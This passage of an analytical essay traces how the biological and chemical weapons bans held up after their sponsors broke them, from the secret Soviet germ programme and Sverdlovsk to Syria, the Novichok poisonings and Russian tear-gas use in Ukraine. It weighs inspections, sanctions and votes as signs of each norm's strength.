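The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined, but it was cheating before the treaty took effect. It ran a secret weapons programme for about 20 years before Russia, its successor, admitted it. Historians can therefore compare what other states did before and after the programme became known.

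### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research. He was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. He also gave up little, since the United States had nuclear weapons and his government saw little military use for biological ones. American and foreign reporters watched the stocks being destroyed.

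Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, whereas earlier talks had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final wording with the United States. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement for the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) points out that the two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification.

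States signed the treaty on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where all three depositaries (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) had a veto. Soviet leaders could sign knowing that nobody would have the right to inspect their laboratories and that they could veto any Security Council action against them.

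### The programme behind the signature

The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed. Part of the new work went to Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian medical organisation, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), by a British biologist who later took part in the inspections, dates Biopreparat's founding to 1973.

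Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, his 2012 history with Raymond Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents with the means to deliver them.

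These numbers make the arsenal look more formidable than it was. The programme had expanded in order to use genetic engineering, but its stocks still consisted of ordinary strains. The bombers that would have delivered the agents could reach Europe and China but no part of the continental United States except Alaska.

Only a handful of officials knew about the expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that it was classified even more highly than the nuclear programme because the treaty was about to make it illegal. This secrecy meant the weapons could not deter anyone. A weapon, unlike a fake account, works without secrecy, so Soviet concealment is better evidence that a norm had some force than the concealment of fake accounts is. It is still not strong evidence, because Moscow had tried to hide its germ weapons since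 the 1920s, long before any treaty banned them, and its generals also wanted the advantage of surprise.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet documents on the decision remain classified, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Historians rely on accounts from scientists on the civilian side, who had no access to decisions at the top.

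Most of the reasons Zilinskas finds for the Soviet programme have little to do with the treaty. A weapons programme had existed since 1928, and its main defender, General Yefim Smirnov, had to answer colleagues who thought it useless. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics after the state had suppressed it for decades. Former colleagues credit him with saying that the party would pay nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal. The armed forces copied almost any new Western technology, and planners could imagine using germs against the survivors of a nuclear war or against China's much larger population.

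The treaty had no inspections, so Soviet leaders could expect to keep their programme secret. The norm also made cheating more valuable, because rivals that had disarmed and stopped expecting biological weapons would be less ready to defend themselves.

Many people inside the programme believed, or said they believed, that the Americans were cheating. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had all had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said the United States was still developing germ weapons. The Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, as its conversion to cancer research was beginning, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services had enough raw information to know the Americans had stopped, but that others in the hierarchy may not have heard this.

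The United States had encouraged the suspicion. The FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American germ and chemical weapons since 1965. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a covert programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to the 2012 history, the deception may have led Moscow to expand its anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg, the book's co-author, told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials, and the Central Committee papers he had obtained, dating from 1986 to 1992, contain no mention of it.

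Leitenberg's later view fits the other evidence better, since the scientists and officials who backed the Soviet programme would have wanted it anyway. But the episode shows how a sponsor can undermine its own promise, because the United States let reporters watch it disarm while its agents told the Soviet Union that it had not.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. When the United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Soviet doctors repeated this explanation to American scientists in 1988, and several of the scientists found it plausible.

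Other states should have reacted to the accident, because a military plant had released a pathogen on a scale that was hard to reconcile with the treaty. Kelly writes that it alerted the West but led to no concerted international response. Without a right to inspect the site, nobody could show that the official explanation was false. The Soviet authorities closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

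Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Sverdlovsk region's party chief during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there, said in May 1992 that the military had caused the deaths. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson investigated in the city and reported in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. Scientists could not settle the cause until 15 years after the outbreak, once the Soviet state had fallen, although an early inspection might have settled it in weeks.

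### Defectors, denials and inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both governments raised the matter privately with Moscow in March 1990, then as many as 15 times with Soviet leaders between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. Kelly thinks that the turmoil of the last Soviet years limited how hard the West could push.

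Gorbachev agreed to visits, and a joint team went to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms had given the staff time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to research on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that special milling machines were for grinding salt. In December a Soviet team visited four American sites, saw derelict equipment from the programme Nixon had closed, and claimed the United States was keeping it in reserve.

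Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that work had continued until March of that year. His April decree declared such work illegal. Ken Alibek, a senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected the same year with new details, and other defectors convinced Washington and London that the work had not stopped. The two governments pressed Russia into a joint statement in September. The text, in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), promised visits to any non-military biological site at any time. For military sites, it promised only a working group to consider reciprocal visits.

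American and British officials visited four sites under the joint statement, from 5 to 16 October 1993 and from 10 to 21 January 1994, according to a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament (1999). One was Obolensk, which a joint team had already visited in 1991. At the other three they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. Inspectors could therefore find evidence even after the hosts had spent years able to remove it, but they could not get into the Defence Ministry's own institutes, which mattered most.

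On the return visits to the United States, the drug company Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and let Russian inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The episode alarmed the whole American drug industry. Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Where American and European money paid to convert Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work, foreigners were let in and could confirm the change. The military institutes stayed closed, and after Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

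### The 2001 protocol and the American projects

Negotiators in Geneva had been working since 1995 on a binding protocol to the treaty that would have introduced declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defensive research and company secrets. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) notes that other states expected objections, but few thought Washington would abandon the negotiations altogether.

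*Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes three secret American projects that the *New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001. Government researchers had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, one of the small bombs that a larger weapon scatters. They had also built a mock germ factory, and they planned to reproduce a genetically modified anthrax strain, made by Russian scientists, that reportedly resisted vaccines. The Defense Department said the projects were lawful because they were defensive.

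Whether that is right depends on the treaty's first article, which has two parts. The first bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". That wording allows a small amount of the modified strain, made to test whether the vaccine for American soldiers still worked. The second bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no express exception for defence. Some experts argued that the bomblet was therefore illegal, since a copy of a weapon is a weapon even when built for research. The government's defenders could reply that a device built to measure a threat is not designed for hostile purposes.

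The text supports either reading, but the US government's conduct made its own reading less convincing. Since 1986 members have promised to declare their biological research to each other every year, and diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left these projects out. If the Soviet Union had secretly built a copy of an American bomblet, officials in Washington would probably not have accepted that it was defensive. But the projects were tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and nobody has shown that they were part of an offensive one.

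Rissanen reports a suspicion that the United States had blocked the protocol to keep inspectors away from such work. The suspicion could do damage even if it was false. When treaty members met that November, the American delegate John Bolton accused Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea of breaking the treaty, and also named Syria and Sudan, which had not joined it. Some delegates thought he was diverting attention from US conduct. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States demanded a formal end to the protocol negotiations, and the chairman adjourned the meeting for a year.

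The collapse also let other states pose as supporters of verification. China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had resisted the compromise draft earlier in the year, but after the American rejection they were among the keenest to resume talks. With Washington certain to refuse, they could support inspections without having to accept them. In 2005 the United States was still accusing Russia of keeping a germ weapons programme, and Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* noted that Washington had blocked the protocol that might have settled the question.

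### Which other states built germ weapons

The known cases suggest that a sponsor's breach does not lead others to cheat. If it did, programmes should have multiplied after 1992. South Africa joined the treaty in 1975 and began a secret programme in 1981. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, and by then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Both programmes began while the Soviet one was still secret, and both had ended by the mid-1990s.

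Later accusations come mostly from the United States and vary in quality. American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Bolton's claim about Iraq was wrong. In its latest available compliance report, the US State Department (2025) assesses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the treaty. Its finding on North Korea is firm. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department as describing "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme there, with capabilities that go back to at least the 1960s. The Washington Times (2025) reports concerns about Chinese military research with possible weapons uses, some of it aided by AI.

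None of these cases is known to have begun as a response to the Soviet exposure, which counts against the fourth prediction. The test is weak, though, because American and British intelligence had suspected the Soviet Union since Sverdlovsk, so the revelations of 1992 were not news to some governments. States may also have avoided biological weapons because germs are hard to control on a battlefield, as Nixon's advisers thought. Most states complied with the norm, but one of its sponsors violated it badly. Fake accounts are cheap and useful to almost any government, so a norm against them could not rely on states having little interest in what it bans.

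### Denial in place of defence

The strongest sign of the norm is that governments still endorse it in words, and none now claims a right to biological weapons. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) puts the convention's membership at 189. Membership grew after Yeltsin's admission. Gorbachev denied the violation, Yeltsin condemned it, and Putin's officials deny it again. The United States defended its own projects as an application of the treaty and never argued that the treaty was out of date. This fits the second prediction, since the treaty has kept its wording and its supporters.

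Russia came closest to openly challenging the ban in 2012. In a newspaper essay that February, Putin listed "genetic" weapons among future systems that could rival nuclear arms in effect and be politically more acceptable. His defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, then told him in a public meeting that the ministry was preparing a plan to develop them. After protests in Russia and abroad, the government deleted Serdyukov's remark from the public transcript, according to Zilinskas and Mauger (2018). It left Putin's essay unchanged. Officials who thought the ban obsolete would have had no reason to delete the remark, but the deletion does not show what the closed institutes were working on.

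This evidence also counts against the first prediction, at least in its stronger form. If hypocrisy had eroded the norm, some states should have left the treaty or stopped endorsing it, and none did. This is closer to what Krasner's account of organised hypocrisy implies.

### Accusations without a judge

States' reactions to breaches were much weaker than their verbal support for the ban. No state imposed a serious penalty on the Soviet Union or Russia for the largest violation in the treaty's history. At the 2001 conference, the United States wanted members to call on violators to end their programmes. Several unaccused states resisted, reportedly because they feared that acknowledging that secret programmes existed and then doing nothing would weaken the treaty further. Their worry resembles Carnegie and Carson's argument about publicising violations.

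Iraq was the exception. UN inspectors gained access after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1995 they forced it to admit that it had run an offensive programme. The case supports the third prediction, about accusations by international bodies, but few states will ever face inspections after a military defeat, as Iraq did.

Weeks after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories were public health and veterinary sites that had received money from an American programme originally set up to secure the remains of Soviet weapons. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such weapons programme and had no mandate to investigate. Russia called a formal consultation of treaty members, which ended without agreement, and then became the first state to use the treaty's complaint procedure in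 the Security Council. On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

Few governments believed Russia, but most of the Council abstained rather than reject the charge outright. The Soviet Union had been making such accusations since 1949, and Leitenberg judges them all to be fabrications. Still, no inspectorate existed to establish whether this one was true, and American officials were relying on their own word about secret work, as they had in 2001.

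### An inspectorate that does not exist

Implementation is the other weak sign. Many members have made germ weapons a crime under their own law, and Yeltsin's decree briefly imposed a similar ban on Russia's state programme. But the treaty has no counterpart to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors to declared chemical sites, and the treaty's annual declarations remain voluntary in practice.

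On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. AI could plausibly sift trade records, scientific papers and satellite images faster than human analysts. But the inspectors of 1991 and 1993 needed access to rooms and records that their hosts controlled, not more analysis, and software cannot examine a military laboratory that its owner will not open. Other governments would also have to trust a system proposed by the United States, which rejected the inspections on offer in 2001.

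A working group of treaty members has spent four years negotiating ways to strengthen the convention. Its August 2026 session made progress on a body to follow scientific developments, but delegates remained divided over controls on the transfer of materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group is due to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027, and after August it had five negotiating days left. When it met again in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

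## Chemical weapons: from the 1925 Geneva Protocol to Syria and Russia

For half a century, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered both chemical and biological weapons. States later negotiated a separate treaty on each, but only the chemical treaty provided for inspections. Sponsors of the ban on chemical weapons broke it, or excused others who did, both before and after inspections began. The chemical record can therefore show how much difference inspections make.

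### A promise not to go first

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured more than a million. At a Geneva conference on the arms trade in 1925, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas, and the delegates agreed instead not to use it in war. The Protocol covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteriological warfare. It left states free to make and store gas and provided for no inspections or penalties.

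The United States started the negotiation and signed the protocol, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against ratification. In December 1926 the Senate sent the text back to committee without a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

Many governments that did join, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, attached reservations under which they would observe the ban only towards other parties, and only until an enemy broke it. This turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. An army could build an arsenal, train with it and ship it to the front without breaking the rule.

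### Ethiopia and the Second World War

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928 without reservation. From December 1935 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but these excluded oil. The League added no sanctions in response to the gas attacks, and it lifted the existing ones in July 1936. Italian officials denied using gas, but also argued that Ethiopian atrocities entitled Italy to take reprisals. Other states had ratified with reservations that let them retaliate against an enemy that broke the Protocol. Even these reservations would not have justified Italy's attacks, because Ethiopia had used no gas. The Italian defence ministry admitted the attacks only in 1996.

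A few years later the main powers fought each other across Europe and did not use their large stocks of gas on the battlefield. However, Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China, and Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps.

Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. President Franklin Roosevelt announced in June 1943 that the United States would never use gas first but would retaliate in kind. German chemists had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but an adviser told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. When Winston Churchill asked his commanders in July 1944 to study a gas attack on Germany, they advised against it, partly because the Germans would retaliate.

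### Vietnam and the meaning of "other gases"

American forces in Vietnam used nearly 7,000 tonnes of CS, a strong tear gas, and sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide on forests and crops. Soldiers pumped or dropped CS into tunnels and bunkers, driving people into the open, where other troops could shoot them.

The US government said that the Protocol did not cover either substance. It argued that the English version bans "other gases" while the equally valid French version bans "similar" ones, which could mean only gases as harmful as the poisonous kind. It also pointed out that police forces used tear gas on their own citizens. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly rejected this reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. Only Australia and Portugal voted with the United States. Britain had told other governments in 1930 that tear gas fell under the ban, but in 1970, when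 it was already using the tear gas CS in Northern Ireland, it announced that the ban did not cover CS.

The Senate refused to approve the Protocol on the government's reading that it did not cover herbicides or tear gas. In 1975 President Gerald Ford broke the deadlock with an executive order that kept this reading but renounced most first use of both in war. American forces could still use herbicides around their own bases, and tear gas to save lives in defensive situations such as a prison-camp riot. The later Chemical Weapons Convention banned tear gas "as a method of warfare" but mentioned herbicides only in its preamble.

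The case fits Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's view that a dispute over how a norm applies can leave the norm clearer. It also counts against the idea that a sponsor's breach makes others stop caring, because the American practice prompted 80 states to endorse the broad reading. But the order appeared only weeks before the war ended, so the clarification came late for the people in the tunnels.

### Iraq's unpunished attacks

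Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and soon added nerve agents. Both countries had joined the Protocol. UN experts confirmed the attacks in March 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986 and never sanctioned Iraq for the attacks. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians.

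The United States and several European governments did not want Iran to win the war. American officials gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions knowing that Iraq was using gas, and after Halabja the State Department suggested that Iran shared the blame. The Senate passed a sanctions bill that September, but the Reagan administration opposed it and it never became law.

The third prediction, that an international body's accusation wins wider support than a sponsor's, fits this case poorly. The UN experts had collected their own evidence and most governments believed them, but few wanted to act on it. The fourth prediction fits better, since Iran later declared that it had started its own chemical weapons programme late in the war. But Iran had a stronger motive than an observer would, because its own soldiers had been the victims.

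Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted in July 1988 that Iraq had used gas and said that Iran had done so first. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Protocol. Arab governments argued at the meeting that nobody could expect them to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. This argument came closer to disputing the norm's validity than anything Italy or the United States had said, and Egypt still stays out of the Chemical Weapons Convention on these grounds.

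### What the 1993 convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, storage, transfer and use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and members cannot attach reservations to its articles. It has 193 members. The United States and Russia, which held the two largest arsenals, were among its main promoters.

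The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a chemical can be one even if it isn't on any list. Fernando Arias, then director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), restated this rule in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity breaks the treaty, whether the chemical is synthetic or occurs naturally, as some frog toxins do.

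New members must declare their weapons, weapons factories and plants that handle certain listed chemicals. OPCW inspectors then watch the weapons being destroyed and visit declared plants to check that nobody is diverting chemicals. Members must also declare the tear gas their police hold, but they don't have to accept regular inspections of it, a gap that matters in Ukraine. Inspectors therefore cannot confirm that the tear gas stays with the police, as Arias acknowledged in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

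The drafters created challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. In almost 30 years no member has asked for one. A government that demanded a search and found nothing would look foolish and might receive a demand in return. Hosts may also limit what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets, so an empty search would not prove innocence.

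The United States, one of the treaty's sponsors, also weakened the system. Its law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty while the Bush administration was preparing for war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

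Even so, the core of the treaty worked. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. But the worst breaches since 1997 involve chemicals that a government hid or never declared.

### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the CWC and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried them abroad for destruction.

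President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything, and it kept using gas. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and had used chlorine in earlier attacks. Syria and Russia said the government's opponents had staged such incidents. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate.

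OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Britain had requested the special session after the poisoning in Salisbury. Until then, the organisation's own fact-finders could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. The new Investigation and Identification Team needs "reasonable grounds" to name a perpetrator, a lower standard than a criminal court's. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team concluded that a helicopter under the control of a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system during an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

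Some governments also punished Syria. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma. In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any member. Even so, Assad's officials kept misleading the inspectors until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

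The new government let the investigators into the country for the first time. But by March 2026 the OPCW's staff had settled only 7 of the 26 questions they had raised about Syria's declarations, and more than 100 sites might still need a visit. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders and learned that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier, although the OPCW had asked the authorities to leave them in place.

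Late in 2025 OPCW members asked the Executive Council to consider restoring Syria's full rights, according to an OPCW announcement. In May 2026 Syria's new leaders located munitions and raw materials, and later another production site. In August OPCW staff verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014. The Syrian state news agency's report by Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, calls the bombs simply chemical weapons. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), which draws on Reuters, specifies that they belonged to the category for unfilled munitions and equipment. The government was also preparing a first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era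 chemical weapons* (2026).

Inspectors in Syria established within a few years, without the government's help, that its declaration was false, but finding the weapons themselves took a change of government. Nobody managed to show that Soviet declarations about the biological programme were false until defectors spoke.

### Salisbury and Navalny

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Five months later, somebody used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and OPCW laboratories confirmed their finding. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found the discarded perfume bottle that held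 the poison, died in July 2018.

British prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denied responsibility and offered several other explanations. In April 2018 the Executive Council rejected its proposal for a joint Russian-British investigation by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. By then, more than 20 countries had expelled about 150 Russian officials, and the United States later added sanctions.

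OPCW members reacted in November 2019 by tightening the ban on Novichok agents, adding them to the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals. They had never changed the lists before, and they did it by consensus, partly on the basis of a proposal from Russia, the government accused of using the poison.

Another poisoning followed in August 2020, when Alexei Navalny, Putin's leading opponent, collapsed on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed a substance of that type. The European Union and Britain sanctioned six Russian officials and a state research institute. Forty-five OPCW members sent Russia formal questions in October 2021, and Russia responded with questions of its own.

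Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in some South American frogs. They had run the investigations themselves and sent the OPCW their conclusion. Arias answered that such a killing would violate the CWC and might also fall under the biological convention, and left the matter to the members.

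### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Russian troops have used tear gas in Ukraine much as American troops did in Vietnam. Drones drop gas grenades into trenches, and soldiers who run out face gunfire or explosives. Ukraine counted more than 4,600 chemical attacks between February 2022 and November 2024, according to Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*, and by November 2026 its count had reached 14,000. Soldiers needed medical care in about 3,000 of these cases, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Both totals come from one side in the war, which may also have become better at recording attacks.

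The evidence is much stronger for tear gas than for anything deadlier. OPCW experts visited Ukraine three times, and after each visit two laboratories, working separately, found the tear gas CS in grenade and soil samples from the front line. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies agreed the following year. The OPCW has not confirmed this. Russia denies using either chemical and says Ukraine uses chloropicrin. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Алешин, 2026), a Russian state television report, gives 6 January and 17 April 2026 as the dates of such attacks.

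The OPCW has no mandate to determine who is responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine. The 2018 decision created an attribution team only for Syria, and Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that extending it to another country would require a new decision by the members. The OPCW may lend expertise to a national investigation, so Ukraine investigated one attack itself.

*Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) describes how a small commercial drone dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The investigators relied on the grenade, samples from the scene and a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. OPCW staff checked how they had collected and stored the evidence and judged that the work met the organisation's standards, which does not amount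 to endorsing the conclusion. Ukrainian prosecutors have since named a Russian colonel as a suspect. Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page report, claiming it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*.

On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons. Their statement, which Fenbert (2026) quotes in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, also asked for "the identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW". The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Dunya News. About 160 OPCW members did not sign.

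A secret ballot gives a better idea of opinion beyond that group. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time in the organisation's history, as EUobserver reported, and has failed to regain it every year since. Its support has shrunk slowly, from 56 votes in 2024 to 51 in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, and to 46 in 2026, according to УНН's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). Governments may have been voting more on the invasion as a whole than on the gas. The penalty is also light, because Russia keeps its vote in the full conference.

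Russia's envoy complained after the latest ballot that a bloc of allied states now held more than a third of the council (Теляшев, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). A Chinese diplomat made a milder version of this complaint at a side event during the OPCW's 2025 conference, saying that members now call for votes where they used to seek consensus (China Daily, 2025). The objection has some substance, since a penalty passed by a divided vote carries less weight with those who opposed it. But requiring consensus would have let Syria and Russia block penalties against themselves.

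Russia still engages with the OPCW, however, which suggests that it does not consider the ban obsolete. In July 2025 it asked the OPCW for a technical visit of the kind Ukraine had received, and Фенин (2026) reports in the Izvestia article *Следствие везли* that Moscow expects one in 2027.

### How the two periods score

| Sign | Under the 1925 Protocol | Under the CWC, since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
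| Agreement in words | Moderate. The United States stayed out until 1975 and many parties kept a right to retaliate, but 149 states reaffirmed the ban in 1989 | Strong. There are 193 members, no reservations, and accused governments deny the act |
| Reactions to breaches | Weak. Neither Italy nor Iraq faced sanctions for using gas | Moderate. Expulsions, sanctions, air strikes, suspended rights and lost seats, with Western states doing most of the work |
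| Compliance | Mixed. The main powers refrained in Europe, but Italy, Japan and Iraq did not, and the United States used tear gas | Strong on declared stockpiles, poor in Syria and Russia |
| Implementation | Weak. Armies kept their gas and no inspectorate existed | Strong, with gaps on tear gas, challenge inspections and attribution outside Syria |

Reactions improved most between the two periods, partly because of the inspectorate. Its reports gave members a basis for voting, and 87 of them voted to suspend Syria, whereas the Security Council took two years to name Iraq. But Syria also mattered less to Western governments than Iraq had in the 1980s, when they wanted Iraq as a counterweight to Iran. The OPCW has penalized Russia less than Syria, although Russia is one of the treaty's sponsors and is accused of three separate kinds of attack.

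There is little support after 1997 for the first prediction, that sponsors' breaches make others object less. No member has left the treaty over Russia's conduct, and the votes against Russia have grown. The fourth prediction is harder to judge. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war, which could be a sign that unpunished breaches spread. Arias said the following March that no member had sent the OPCW a sufficiently substantiated request to act, and that its staff could not start an investigation on their own.

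### Why the taboo holds

The political scientist Richard Price argued in his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* that the special horror of gas is a product of history. Shrapnel and fire are as cruel, yet armies accept them. Governments had agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to fire shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anybody had a workable one, so gas was already suspect when it reached the battlefield in 1915. Long-standing contempt for poison as a treacherous weapon also carried over to gas. After the war, politicians and campaigners on both sides exaggerated what gas could do to cities, which made it seem different from other weapons. Restraint in the Second World War then made its use look abnormal, so each later breach drew attention.

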